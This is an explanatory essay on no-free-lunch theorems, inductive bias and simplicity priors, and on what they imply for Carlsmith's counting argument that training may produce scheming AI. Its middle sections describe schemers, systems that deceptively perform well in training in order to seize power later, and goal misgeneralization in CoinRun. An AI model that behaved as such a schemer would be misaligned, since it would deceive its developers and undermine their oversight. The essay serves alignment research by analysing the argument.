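# No-free-lunch theorems and uniform counting over possible AI goals

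## Learning from examples and the counting argument about AI goals

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which a program works out a rule from examples, instead of following a rule that a programmer wrote. Any finite set of examples fits many rules that disagree about cases outside the set, so the examples alone can't determine which rule is true. The no-free-lunch theorems, a family of results in learning theory, show mathematically that if every possible rule is equally likely to be the true one, no learning method predicts new cases better than chance. In practice, however, machine learning often predicts new cases very well.

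Some writers on AI risk reason in a similar way about the goals of AI systems. They argue that many different goals would lead a system to behave well during training, that most of those goals are not the one its developers want, and that training will therefore probably produce an unwanted one. This is a counting argument, an inference from "most possibilities in this set have property X" to "the actual outcome will probably have property X". A much-discussed version comes from Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report he wrote at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy.

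### Guessing a rule from three pairs

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a small example in which the possible functions can be counted. An unknown function maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a whole number in the same range. A learner sees that it maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and must predict where it maps 0.

The unknown function is the *target function*, the true rule from inputs to outputs that the learner is trying to recover. The three pairs are the *training data*, and the other sixteen inputs are unseen. Most people will answer 0, because the function f(x) = x fits all three pairs. But so does

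f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11),

with the arithmetic wrapping round at 19 the way a clock wraps round at 12. The product is zero at 4, 8 and 11, so this function matches the data perfectly, and it sends 0 to 9.

Each of the sixteen unseen inputs could map to any of nineteen outputs, so 19¹⁶ functions (about 288 quintillion) fit the three observed pairs. These functions divide equally among the nineteen possible outputs for 0, with about 15 quintillion for each. The three pairs rule out all but one in 6,859 of the original functions, but they don't narrow down the value at 0.

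What the learner should conclude depends on its *prior*, the weights it gives to the possibilities before it sees any data. A *uniform prior* gives every possibility in a stated set the same weight. With a uniform prior over all the functions, the learner gives each answer at 0 a probability of 1/19, both before and after it sees the three pairs. An online explainer, *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies*, compares this to a function made by rolling a die once for each input. Knowing the rolls for 4, 8 and 11 doesn't help in guessing the roll for 0.

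Now change the prior a little. Suppose the learner reserves a weight of one in a thousand for f(x) = x and spreads the rest evenly over all the functions. The data leave the reserved weight untouched and wipe out nearly everything else, so the probability of f(x) = x climbs from 0.1% to about 87%. The learner has gone from having no idea to being fairly confident that 0 goes to 0, on the same three pairs. (If it had reserved that thousandth for the cubic function instead, it would be just as confident that 0 goes to 9.)

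Most practical learners don't have an explicit table of weights like this. The broader term *inductive bias* covers whatever makes a learner favor some of the functions that fit its training data over others. It might be a restriction to straight lines, a preference for short formulas, or a side effect of how the algorithm searches.

Justifying one inductive bias over another is surprisingly hard without appealing to the answer one already expects. Straight lines are not a safer bet than cubics just because there are fewer of them. The nineteen-number world has 361 straight lines and 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less, but Ebtekar and colleagues point out that one can also write down a family of exactly 361 cubics, all starting with x³ − 4x², which includes the awkward function above. That family feels rigged because they built it after looking at the data, but someone with no prior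 preference for straight lines would have no grounds for calling the lines natural and the cubics contrived. A preference for low degree is also unreliable, since it does terribly on the function that rounds each number down to a multiple of ten, which most people would call simple.

The usual reason for starting from a uniform prior is the *principle of indifference*, which assigns possibilities equal probability when one knows of no reason to favour any of them. This gives the right answer for an ordinary die. The principle has well-known paradoxes, which arise because the probabilities depend on how one divides up the possibilities, but the problem in the three-pairs example is more basic. If all target functions are given equal weight to represent ignorance about which is correct, a learner cannot learn anything about unseen inputs from any amount of data.

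### From functions to goals

An AI system that acts in the world is also a function. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) treat the situations the system observes as the inputs and its actions as the outputs. Two settings of a neural network's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) can both score well in training but lead to different actions in new situations. Which setting training produces depends on inductive biases and on luck, such as the parameters' random starting values.

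So far this is the three-pairs problem again, but the failures can look different. A system that has generalised badly may act incompetently, or it may continue to act competently while pursuing a goal nobody asked for.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard example. The researchers trained an agent to play a platform game called CoinRun using reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training strengthens those that bring reward. The agent starts at the left of a level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and receives a reward of 10 when it reaches a coin. Throughout training, the coin was at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agent still got past the obstacles perfectly well, but it generally ignored the coin and carried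 on to the end of the level.

Getting the coin was the *intended goal*, the one the developers wanted the system to have. Getting to the right-hand end is a *proxy goal*, an unintended goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it in other situations. Both are *training-compatible goals*, meaning that a system with either goal would behave in training in the way that training rewards. "Go to the tall wall" would also have earned full reward. Langosco and colleagues ran extra experiments to distinguish it from "move right", and "move right" fit the results better.

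"Training-compatible" comes from Krakovna and Kramar (2023), *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They define the set of all reward functions (rules that assign a number to each state of the world) for which the trained agent's choices in the training situations are the best available. They assume that the agent's goal is drawn uniformly from this set, and list this as a simplification they hope later work will relax.

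Researchers use the word "goal" in different senses. For Krakovna and Kramar, it means internal representations of outcomes that the system favours or disfavours. Shah and colleagues require only that the system's behaviour can be viewed as doing some task well, whatever is going on inside. The CoinRun agent clearly has a goal in this weaker sense. The argument about scheming requires something closer to the stronger sense, as Carlsmith acknowledges when he assumes systems that use a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives.

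Unlike the CoinRun agent, a *schemer* is deceptive. It behaves well in training because this serves some other goal it holds. Carlsmith means in particular systems that do this to gain power later, for themselves or for other AIs. Suppose developers reward a system for collecting gold coins, but its goal is to have as many paperclips as possible over all of time. If the system understands that it is in training and concludes that the best way to get paperclips in the end is to look like an excellent coin collector now, it will collect coins very well. Its goal is therefore training-compatible, even though it has nothing to do with coins.

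The counting argument relies on that last feature. A schemer's goal can be almost anything, while a proxy goal like the one in CoinRun has to stay close to the intended goal, at least in the training situations.

### The strict argument

Carlsmith supposes that the developers train their system with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts a network's parameters step by step. He then compares the kinds of system that would do well, which are those whose goal is the intended one, those whose goal is a close proxy for it, those whose goal is reward for its own sake, and schemers. His "strict counting argument" runs as follows.

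1. A non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to do well in training. If training rewards gold coins, it has to want gold coins, or something that goes very closely with gold coins, or the reward itself.
2. A schemer can do well with any of a huge range of goals, provided that they concern what happens after the training episode (the stretch of time over which training pushes the system to perform) and that scheming really is a good way to advance them. Paperclips, staples and happiness would all serve.
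3. So there are more possible schemers that do well in training than possible non-schemers that do.
4. So, other things equal, SGD will select a schemer.

The strict argument is better than the crude claim that an AI will probably have a bad goal because most possible goals are bad. Carlsmith compares the crude version to arguing that nobody will ever build a car because almost no arrangement of car parts is a car. That reasoning leaves out the fact that engineers choose the arrangement. The strict argument accounts for selection by excluding every system that performs badly in training and counting only the rest.

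The weak point is the move from step 3 to step 4, which Carlsmith doesn't trust. The move works most naturally if SGD behaves like a uniform draw from all the individual models that do well. He doubts that this is a good approximation, because schemers and non-schemers differ in ways that might affect which SGD selects. One could instead apply the principle of indifference to individual models, arguing that SGD surely favours some over others but, since nobody knows which, each is equally likely to be a favourite.

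It isn't obvious that uniform counting should apply to individual models rather than to classes of models. Carlsmith imagines predicting where Bob had dinner in a town with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If Bob picked a restaurant at random, he probably ate at a Chinese one. If he picked a cuisine first, and you don't know his tastes, the ten-to-one ratio is much weaker evidence. SGD might likewise favour one class of models over another, in which case the number of models in each class would matter little.

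He also uses a calculation to show that even extremely lopsided counts need not be decisive. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every goal of another kind, a ratio he made up. If each step of gradient descent can halve the number of remaining candidate goals, a hundred steps are enough to cancel the imbalance. A very large training run may take more than a million steps, though he hasn't checked that estimate carefully.

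I would be wrong to read this as showing that training will cancel it.

The halvings only help if they rule out a larger share of schemers than of other models. By assumption, both do equally well in training, so removing poor performers won't separate them. SGD would have to favor non-schemers for some other reason. Carlsmith thinks there may well be one, because a schemer has to work out that it should play along and keep checking whether it's time to stop, and that extra reasoning could reduce its performance.

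### The hazy argument

Carlsmith gives most weight to a looser version, which he calls the "hazy counting argument". He argues that there seem to be many ways for a model to end up a schemer and still do well in training, at least if scheming is a good strategy. So, without some further reason to think training won't select a schemer, we should give substantive weight to the possibility that it will.

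The number of goals still matters to Carlsmith's argument here, but he no longer converts it into a probability. He notes that a model could in principle do well in training because it wants the lab's staff to get pay rises. He doesn't think this possibility deserves serious weight by default, because it depends on one peculiar goal, whereas scheming could arise from a great many.

This makes the hazy argument harder to refute and also harder to use, since nothing in it fixes how much weight is "substantive". Carlsmith admits that the argument is unprincipled and informal, and wonders whether it moves him mainly because he spends his time among people who take scheming seriously. His overall estimate is about 25% that a goal-directed system would be performing well in substantial part as a way of seeking power, if it were somewhat better than humans, aware of its situation, and trained by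 the standard methods of 2023 on varied, lengthy real-world tasks. By his account, he reached that number by gut feeling after weighing many considerations for and against, rather than by counting possible goals.

### The same inference twice

In its general form, the strict argument is that many candidates fit the training data but few of them do what is wanted on new cases, so training will probably produce one that doesn't.

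The same argument can be made about functions instead of goals. Of the 288 quintillion functions that fit the three pairs, exactly one agrees with the target on all sixteen unseen inputs. The conclusion would be that a learner that fits the three pairs will almost certainly fail to match the target on the rest. The premises are true by simple arithmetic, but people and machines successfully extend patterns like this one all the time, so the step from the count to the probability must be wrong. Belrose and Pope, in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), base their criticism of Carlsmith on the similarity between this argument and the one about goals.

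Learning theory can explain where the counting argument goes wrong for functions. Learners don't choose evenly among the functions that fit the data, and the problems they face aren't spread evenly over all functions either. A learner succeeds when its inductive bias favors the functions it will actually encounter. The learner that reserved a thousandth of its weight for the cubic also had an inductive bias, but if the target was f(x) = x, that bias made it confidently wrong.

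SGD surely doesn't choose evenly among the goals compatible with training. That blocks the strict argument as it stands, but SGD could still favor the intended goal, a proxy, or a schemer's goals. So does the counting argument fail for goals for the same reason it fails for functions?

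## What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

The proof for learning from examples takes a few lines. It repeats the count from the three-pairs example with letters in place of the numbers.

Suppose there are n possible inputs and k possible labels for each, and the learner has seen the correct labels of m inputs. A function that fits the data must agree with it on those m inputs but can give any of the k labels to each of the other n − m, so kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit. Fixing the label of one unseen input leaves n − m − 1 inputs free, so exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of the fitting functions give that input that label, whichever label it is. If all functions were equally likely before the learner saw any labels, any guess about an unseen input is therefore right with probability 1/k.

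The three-pairs example from Ebtekar and colleagues is the case with n = k = 19 and m = 3. The proof holds however the learner arrives at its guess, whether it is a neural network or a rule that always answers 7. The learner need not even fit the data it has seen, because the remaining candidates all produce the same training data, and no procedure that uses only that data can tell them apart.

Every learner has the same spread of results, as well as the same average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, illustrate this with a person who predicts on three mornings whether the breakfast oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on the mornings before. There are 8 possible histories and 128 possible prediction rules. Every rule gets all three mornings right in one history, two right in three histories, one right in three, and none right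 in one. Across the eight histories, expecting tasty oatmeal after tasty oatmeal works exactly as well as expecting the opposite. In the nineteen-number world, every learner averages 0.84 correct answers on the sixteen unseen inputs and has a 42% chance of getting none right.

Holding back some data for a test doesn't help either. Suppose a researcher picks a function at random from those that fit the three pairs, checks it on five further inputs, and throws it away if it makes a mistake. The researcher would need about 2.5 million tries on average to find one that passes. On each of the eleven remaining inputs, that function would still have only a one-in-nineteen chance of being right.

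### History

David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that no amount of past experience logically guarantees that the future will resemble it. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) describes the first theorems as, loosely speaking, a formalization of concerns that go back to Hume. The mathematician David Wolpert published an early version of the learning results in 1992. In 1994 Cullen Schaffer, citing Wolpert, presented a version as a "conservation law for generalization performance", meaning that a learner's gains over chance on some targets must be balanced by losses on others. Wolpert published a fuller treatment in 1996, and he credits the name "no free lunch" to the computer scientist David Haussler. Wolpert and William Macready proved similar theorems for search in 1997.

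### The inner-product formula

The uniform case is a special case of a more useful result. Wolpert derived a formula for how well a learner performs under any distribution of targets. For a single unseen input x, if we just count right answers, it reduces to

accuracy at x = Σ P(learner guesses y | data) × P(target gives y | data),

where the sum runs over all k labels y. This is an inner product: write the learner's probabilities in one list and the world's in another, multiply them entry by entry, and add up the results. The first list depends only on the learning algorithm, and the second only on which targets actually occur, given the data.

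If every entry in the second list is 1/k, the sum is 1/k whatever the first list contains, which is the no-free-lunch theorem again. Suppose instead that targets come from the lopsided distribution described earlier, which gives f(x) = x a probability of one in a thousand. After seeing the three pairs, a learner that predicts that 0 goes to 0 will be right about 88% of the time. A learner that fits the cubic and predicts 9 will be right 0.7% of the time, well below the 5.3% it would get by guessing at random.

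The general version works with whole functions. Write d for the data, f for a possible target, h for a possible hypothesis of the learner, and c for the cost of the learner's mistakes on unseen inputs. Then

P(c | d) = ∫ P(h | d) P(f | d) M(f, h) df dh,

where M(f, h) encodes whether hypothesis h would incur cost c if the target were f. The learner and the world again enter through separate terms, and performance depends on how well they match.

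Real problems aren't uniformly distributed, as people often say in reply to the theorems. But Wolpert points out that this doesn't justify any particular algorithm. An algorithm benefits from a non-uniform distribution only if its biases match that distribution.

### The conditions

The theorem applies only to *off-training-set error*, the error a learner makes on inputs that were not in its training data. If we also count the training inputs, memorising the training data helps. In the nineteen-number world, a learner that remembers the three pairs and guesses elsewhere has an expected accuracy of about 20% over all nineteen inputs, compared with 5% for one that ignores the data.

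This choice matters because most of learning theory counts all the inputs. It also includes guarantees that seem to favour some algorithms without assuming anything about the target. Wolpert reconciles these with his theorems by looking at what each calculation holds fixed. The guarantees typically fix the target and average over the data sets it might have produced, whereas a practitioner has one known data set and an unknown target. He argues that, however large the set of inputs is, one cannot legitimately derive a ranking of algorithms on unseen inputs from those guarantees without assuming something about which targets are likely.

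The result also depends on the loss function, which sets the penalty for each wrong answer. The formula above needs a symmetric loss, one in which guessing a when the truth is b has the same penalty as guessing b when the truth is a. For all learners to tie, every guess must also have the same total penalty when summed over all possible true labels. Counting right and wrong answers meets this condition, but squared error doesn't, although it is symmetric. For example, if the true value is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 18, always guessing 9 gives an average squared error of 30, while always guessing 0 gives 111. Some guesses therefore do better than others under squared error, but the best guess here is 9 whatever the data are, so the data still don't help.

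The remaining condition is the uniform prior, or equivalently a plain average over all targets. The result depends almost entirely on this condition. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite a 1995 analysis by Rao and co-authors, who described a world with this distribution as one in which learning is impossible by definition. Rao's group also found that the result holds under some non-uniform distributions, provided they have a certain symmetry.

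### Search and shuffled decks

The search theorems concern algorithms that look for an input with a high (or low) value of some unknown function. Such an algorithm checks the function's value at one input at a time, uses the values it has already observed to choose the next input, and never visits the same input twice. Wolpert and Macready proved that, averaged over all possible functions, every such algorithm performs equally well by any measure based on the values it observes. For example, an algorithm that moves towards higher values finds the peak no faster, on average, than one that moves towards lower values.

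*Intelligent Design and the NFL Theorems* (Häggström, 2005) gives a proof that makes the result look almost trivial. Choosing a function uniformly at random is like rolling a fair die for each input to set its value. Whichever new input the algorithm visits next, the value there is a fresh roll, so its strategy can't affect the probabilities of the values it sees.

He then compares the result to finding the ace of spades in a well-shuffled deck laid face down. No order of turning over the cards is better than any other. *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, by Igel and Toussaint, gives the average number of cards turned over to find a winning card as (number of cards + 1)/(number of winning cards + 1), which is 26.5 for the ace of spades and 10.6 for any ace.

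The deck also shows that the no-free-lunch result for search holds under a weaker assumption than the uniform one. Its cards are not independent rolls, since there is exactly one ace of spades, but all strategies still tie because the deck is shuffled. A set of functions is *closed under permutation* if, for every function in it, the set also contains every function made by reassigning the same values to the inputs in a different order. Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved in 2001 that if the target is equally likely to be any member of a set of functions, all search algorithms perform equally well if and only if the set is closed under permutation.

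Igel and Toussaint illustrate this with the sixteen functions that assign 0 or 1 to each of four inputs. The four functions that assign 1 to exactly one input form a closed set. If you add one function that assigns 1 to exactly two inputs, the set is no longer closed, because the other five such functions are missing.

They also removed the requirement that all members of the set be equally likely. In their version, all search algorithms have the same average performance if and only if any two functions that are rearrangements of each other have the same probability. Functions that are not rearrangements of each other can have different probabilities. The condition is sufficient because the earlier theorem applies to each group of rearrangements separately. To see that it is also necessary, suppose that f and its rearrangement g have different probabilities. One algorithm reads the inputs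 in a fixed order, and another reads them in an order that gives the same sequence of values on g as the first algorithm sees on f. If that exact sequence scores one point and any other scores zero, the first algorithm's average score is the probability of f and the second's is the probability of g, so their averages differ.

Streeter (2003), in *Two Broad Classes of Functions for Which a No Free Lunch Result Does Not Hold*, gives an equivalent condition in terms of learning. All search algorithms perform equally well if and only if the values seen so far never give a reason to expect a different value at one unseen input than at another. He imagines sampling a thousand strings from each of two families and finding average scores of 0.7 for the first and 0.3 for the second. Someone who accepts the condition must treat this difference as an extraordinary coincidence, and has no reason to expect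 a higher score from the first family when drawing one more string from each.

The permutation condition is enough for search but not for prediction. Suppose the target is either 0 everywhere or 1 everywhere, with equal probability. These two functions form a closed set, since rearranging a constant changes nothing, and all search algorithms do indeed tie. But a learner that sees a single label can predict all the others perfectly. Prediction is hopeless only if the labels at unseen inputs stay evenly spread whatever the learner has seen. (Permutations of reward functions play a similar role in some proofs about AI systems.)

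Closed sets are extremely rare. A closed set has to include all the rearrangements of a function or none of them. With four inputs and two possible values, the functions fall into five groups of rearrangements, one for each possible number of 1s, so 2⁵ − 1 = 31 of the 65,535 non-empty sets are closed. With eight inputs, 511 of about 10⁷⁷ are closed. Igel and Toussaint also note that a randomly chosen probability distribution over functions satisfies their more general condition with probability zero.

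Closed sets of functions are rare, but the sets that people meet in practice might still have been among them. Concluding from their rarity that the search theorem never applies in practice would be another counting argument, this time over sets of functions. Igel and Toussaint recognise this and argue from structure instead. Inputs usually have neighbours, and real problems usually limit how sharply values change between neighbours. If that limit rules out the steepest jumps that the set's own range of values would allow, the set cannot be closed, because shuffling the values would create those jumps. It follows that some search algorithm will beat another on such problems by some measure. The argument doesn't identify which one, and they call the result a "Free Appetizer" rather than a free lunch.

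### Learning from earlier problems

A good track record on past problems is not enough to justify a bias, such as a preference for straight lines, because choosing a bias by its record is also a learning problem.

Ebtekar and colleagues reuse the original proof to cover a learner that has already seen the solutions to other problems. They consider a series of N problems, each with its own target function from n inputs to k labels, where the learner has seen the full solutions to the first m. There are kⁿ possible target functions, which can be numbered. The series is then itself a function from each position to the number of the target there, so the original counting argument applies, with N inputs and kⁿ labels. If every series is equally likely, the next target is equally likely to be any of the kⁿ functions, whatever the earlier ones were.

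The nineteen-number world has 19¹⁹ functions, or about two septillion. A learner could find that the answer was f(x) = x on a million problems in a row and still have to give it a probability of one in two septillion on the next.

The theorems also apply to evolution, at least on its own. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine an infinite population of creatures, each born with a fixed function from the nineteen numbers to themselves. Each day the creatures receive one number, and only those whose function returns it unchanged survive. After days with 4, 8 and 11, every survivor handles those three correctly. If the original population was spread evenly over all functions, only one survivor in nineteen will make it through a fourth day with a new number. Selection has removed nearly all the creatures without making the rest any better at new inputs. It can make them better only if the starting population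 already contains more of some functions than others.

Someone who starts out thinking that problems in a series tend to resemble each other can still learn a great deal from a track record on the earlier ones. But that starting assumption can't itself come from the track record, so Ebtekar and colleagues look for a bias they can defend on other grounds.

Wolpert has a related theorem that averages over probability distributions instead of functions. If one search algorithm beats another under some distributions of problems, it must lose by a corresponding amount under the rest. In 1996 he took this as evidence that the uniform distribution is the average case rather than a pathological one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald are unconvinced, because giving all distributions equal weight needs justification just as giving all functions equal weight does. I think they are clearly right, since Wolpert's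 proof works by showing that a uniform average over distributions gives every function the same average weight, which brings back the uniform prior over functions.

### What does not follow from the theorems

Wolpert doesn't believe that real problems are uniformly distributed. He writes that the theorems have strong implications for anyone who does, but "in no sense should they be interpreted as advocating such a distribution". He uses the uniform distribution as a tool for comparing algorithms and exposing assumptions people make without noticing. Even in 1996 he stressed that he was not claiming all algorithms are equivalent in practice.

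Wolpert's favourite example is cross-validation, a standard way of choosing between learning methods. A researcher holds back part of the data, tests each method on it, and picks the one that does best. Wolpert compares this with anti-cross-validation, which picks the one that does worst. Averaged over all targets, the two procedures do equally well on unseen inputs. Nobody would use anti-cross-validation, so everyone must be assuming something about which targets are likely. Wolpert says nobody has ever managed to write that assumption down formally.

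In 1996 Wolpert went further and argued that people have no formal justification for using an algorithm unless they can show that the true distribution suits it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that the burden of proof is on Wolpert, because he needs the uniform distribution to conclude that all algorithms are equivalent. They defend a weaker conclusion that doesn't need it: for any algorithm that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another such algorithm does well. In a standard textbook theorem of this form, for any learner that sees no more than half of the possible inputs, there is a two-label target on which its expected error is at least a quarter, while some other learner makes no errors. The theorem doesn't assign a probability to meeting such a target, so it can't support a prediction that a given learner will probably fail.

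#### Dembski on evolution

William Dembski, a leading proponent of intelligent design, tried to derive such a prediction from the search theorem. In his 2002 book *No Free Lunch*, he treats evolution as a search through possible DNA sequences for ones that produce complex organisms. There are roughly 10^1,800,000,000 possible sequences up to the length of the human genome, which is about three billion base pairs. Blind search would have no realistic chance of finding one that produces a complex organism. The theorem implies that no other algorithm does better on average, so Dembski concludes that evolution could succeed only if an intelligent designer had matched the algorithm to the problem.

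Häggström accepts the calculation about blind search but rejects the uniform assumption. If every possible fitness function were equally likely, a genome's fitness would be unrelated to the fitness of similar genomes. Changing one letter of a healthy person's DNA would be as bad as assembling a new genome at random, and human DNA mutates often enough that we would all be dead. In reality, most such changes have little or no effect, and similar sequences tend to have similar fitness. Häggström calls this clustering, and it allows a step-by-step search to make progress.

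Dembski answers that a designer must have caused any departure from uniformity, but Häggström sees no reason to expect natural processes to produce a uniform distribution. Similar causes often have similar effects, and ordinary biology can explain why they do in this case. For instance, much of human DNA doesn't code for anything.

Häggström argues that the uniform average gives practically no weight to clustered landscapes. This answers the possible defence that the average is the fairest choice because it includes them along with the disordered ones. He imagines testing a thousand pairs of neighbouring sequences, each pair far from the others, and finding that the two members of each pair nearly always have similar fitness. Any biologist would infer that fitness is clustered in general, but under the uniform assumption the next pair would be as unpredictable as the first.

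#### Van Rooij on human-like AI

A more recent argument concerns machine learning itself. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claimed to have formally proved that creating systems with human-like cognition is computationally intractable, meaning roughly that the computation required becomes infeasible as the problem gets bigger. They imagine an engineer who can draw as many examples as she likes of situations paired with human behaviour. She must find a program of limited size that produces suitable behaviour noticeably more often than chance.

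Their proof connects this task to a problem that computer scientists know to be intractable. In that problem, you receive a source of labelled examples and a promise that either some small program predicts the labels perfectly or no small program does meaningfully better than chance, and you have to decide which is true. An efficient learner that worked on every source would solve this problem, because you could run it and check whether its program beat chance. So no efficient learner can work on every source.

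Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, locates the error in the word "every". The proof covers every source that a computer can sample from efficiently, including ones whose labels come from a cryptographic hash function, which is designed to make its outputs look patternless. The engineer needs a learner that works on human behaviour, which is one source with a great deal of structure. Human chess moves, for example, mostly follow the rules of chess. Van Rooij and colleagues never show that human behaviour is as hard to learn as labels from a hash function.

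He tests the proof by applying it to other learning problems. Nothing in the mathematics refers to human behaviour, so one could substitute ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled photographs, and "prove" that learning to classify them is intractable, even though neural networks learned to do that years ago. The same argument would rule out the easy task of learning to tell whether an image's average brightness is above or below the midpoint.

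This assumption is related to the uniform prior but not identical to it. Van Rooij and colleagues require success on the worst source of data, not on average over all sources. Their obstacle is a shortage of computing time, whereas the no-free-lunch theorems hold even for a learner with unlimited time. But both arguments take a result about almost arbitrary data and apply it to data that aren't arbitrary. Guerzhoy adds that any real learner has inductive biases, which could suit human behaviour even if an unguided search would be hopeless. He doesn't claim to know that suitable biases exist, or that learning human-like behaviour from data is tractable.

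## Which priors let a learner beat chance

To beat chance on unseen inputs, a learner needs a non-uniform prior that favours the kinds of targets it will meet. The usual proposal is to favour simple functions, following Occam's razor. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives the example of a sky that has been blue for a thousand years. "Always blue" is one of a vast number of sequences that fit the record, but it is by far the easiest to describe. A learner whose prior gives simpler sequences more weight can learn from the record.

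### Description length

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, in some fixed programming language. A string of a million 1s has low complexity because a very short program can print it. For a record of a million coin tosses, the shortest program almost certainly has to contain essentially the whole record, so the complexity is about a million bits.

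The same measure works for functions. A table of 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 bits, one for each possible input, can specify any yes/no function of 20-bit inputs. But a short program can generate the whole table for the function that answers yes when the first bit is 1.

Few tables have a short program, because there are few short programs. Fewer than one string in a million has a program at least 21 bits shorter than the string itself. A uniform prior over functions therefore assigns nearly all its probability to targets with no pattern.

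A *simplicity prior* gives more weight to possibilities with shorter descriptions in a chosen language. The standard weight for a description of L bits is about 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves the weight. This is the chance of producing the description by tossing a fair coin for each bit. The weights add up to at most 1 if no description is the beginning of a longer one.

Ray Solomonoff proposed the best-known version in 1964. It adds up the weights of all the programs that produce a given output, with shorter programs weighted more heavily. Nobody can compute it exactly, because no general procedure can determine which programs will eventually produce that output.

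### A free lunch under the simplicity prior

Lattimore and Hutter proved that a learner can beat chance if targets come from Solomonoff's prior, rescaled so that the weights add up to 1. In their setting each input is a string of n bits, each label is 0 or 1, and the learner sees the labels of all but k inputs. For any k, once n is large enough, some algorithm has an expected error rate below one half on the inputs it hasn't seen.

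To beat chance on average, the learner only has to beat it in one case and do no worse in the others. Suppose every label it has seen is 1. The function that is 1 everywhere fits these labels, and its weight stays above a fixed amount however large n gets, because a program that prints 1s doesn't have to grow. The other 2ᵏ − 1 functions that fit each have a 0 at one or more of the k unseen inputs. Their weights shrink towards zero as n grows, because their programs have to specify where the 0s are. So when n is large, the learner can predict 1 and expect to beat chance. In every other case it can give whichever constant answer, 0 or 1, has the lower expected error, and do no worse than chance.

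Lattimore and Hutter call this result "extremely weak". The learner has seen nearly every label, and its advantage may be tiny.

They also analyse an algorithm that picks the simplest function that fits the training data. If the training inputs are a small random sample from a large, easily described set, the algorithm's error rate on the rest of the set is at most about 2K/m, where K is the complexity of the target function and m is the number of training examples. For a 100-bit target and 10,000 examples, that is 2%. This approximation omits some constants, which they put at around 100 to 500 each, so the full bound would be several percentage points higher.

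This bound doesn't depend on how often simple targets occur. But if the target is a typical draw from the uniform prior, K is about as large as the number of inputs, and the bound exceeds 1.

### How compressible real data are

These results help in practice only if real targets are simple. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) argues that they are, and supports this by compressing the labels of real datasets.

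To illustrate the method with made-up numbers, suppose you want to send someone the labels of 50,000 photographs in ten categories, and they already have the photographs. Sent directly, each label takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, or about 166,000 bits in total. If you have a classifier that always gives the correct label a probability of one half, a standard coding method needs only one bit per label, or 50,000 bits. You also have to send the classifier and the decoding software, but if together they take less than 116,000 bits, you have compressed the labels.

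Goldblum and colleagues did this with simple neural networks trained on tables of data, and with image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of labelled photographs. For most of the tables and both photograph collections, the total, including the compressed network, was well below the number of bits needed to send the labels directly. If the labels had been assigned uniformly at random, the chance of saving even 100 bits would have been less than one in 2⁹⁹. So the labels are certainly not a draw from the uniform prior.

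They also prove their own no-free-lunch theorem. When the labels are random, it is overwhelmingly likely that no classifier with a short description can fit even the training labels well, because the classifier needs roughly one bit of description for every bit it saves in encoding the labels.

People collect datasets whose labels they expect to be predictable, so these datasets are not a random sample of all possible problems. This selection matters little for explaining why machine learning works on the problems people give it, but it matters more for predicting success on new kinds of problems. Goldblum and colleagues offer some evidence that structure carries over between fields, since networks designed for images also did well on tabular data on advertising clicks and flight delays.

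### The Occam bound

A simplicity prior also yields a guarantee for any particular hypothesis that fits the data. Before seeing any data, give each hypothesis h a weight P(h), with all the weights adding up to at most 1. Then draw n examples independently from some distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis that fits all n examples satisfies

error ≤ (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / n,

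where the error is the probability of a wrong label on a new example from the same distribution.

To see why, suppose a hypothesis h has an error rate above ε. It gets each example right with probability below 1 − ε, so it fits all n with probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). If ε is the right-hand side of the bound, e^(−εn) equals δ × P(h). These probabilities add up to at most δ over all the hypotheses that violate their bounds, because the weights P(h) add up to at most 1. So the probability that any of those hypotheses fits the data is at most δ.

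A hypothesis with a 100-bit description has P(h) = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so ln(1/P(h)) is about 69.3. With δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is about 3.0. If n = 10,000, dividing the sum of these two terms by n gives an error of at most about 0.7%.

If we replace the simplicity prior with a uniform prior over all 2^1,048,576 yes/no functions of 20-bit inputs, ln(1/P(h)) is about 726,800 and the bound is about 73. An error rate can't exceed 1, so this bound rules nothing out. Lowering it to 50%, the error rate of a coin toss, takes about 1.45 million examples, more than there are possible inputs.

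Goldblum and colleagues use a version of the bound that allows the hypothesis to make mistakes on the training data. In this version, the error exceeds the training error by at most the square root of (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/(2n). This bound is looser when the fit is perfect, and gives 6% for the 100-bit hypothesis.

The Occam bound holds for every target, even a completely random one, without contradicting the no-free-lunch theorem. If the target is random and 10,000 examples are drawn uniformly from all the 20-bit inputs, the chance that even one 100-bit hypothesis fits them all is below one in 2⁹⁰⁰⁰. If one did, the fit would be a fluke, and the hypothesis would still probably be wrong on about half of the unseen inputs. The bound would still hold, because it limits only how often misleading data turn up. Anyone who concludes that a short hypothesis is probably accurate because it fits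 the data is also assuming that the target didn't come from the uniform prior.

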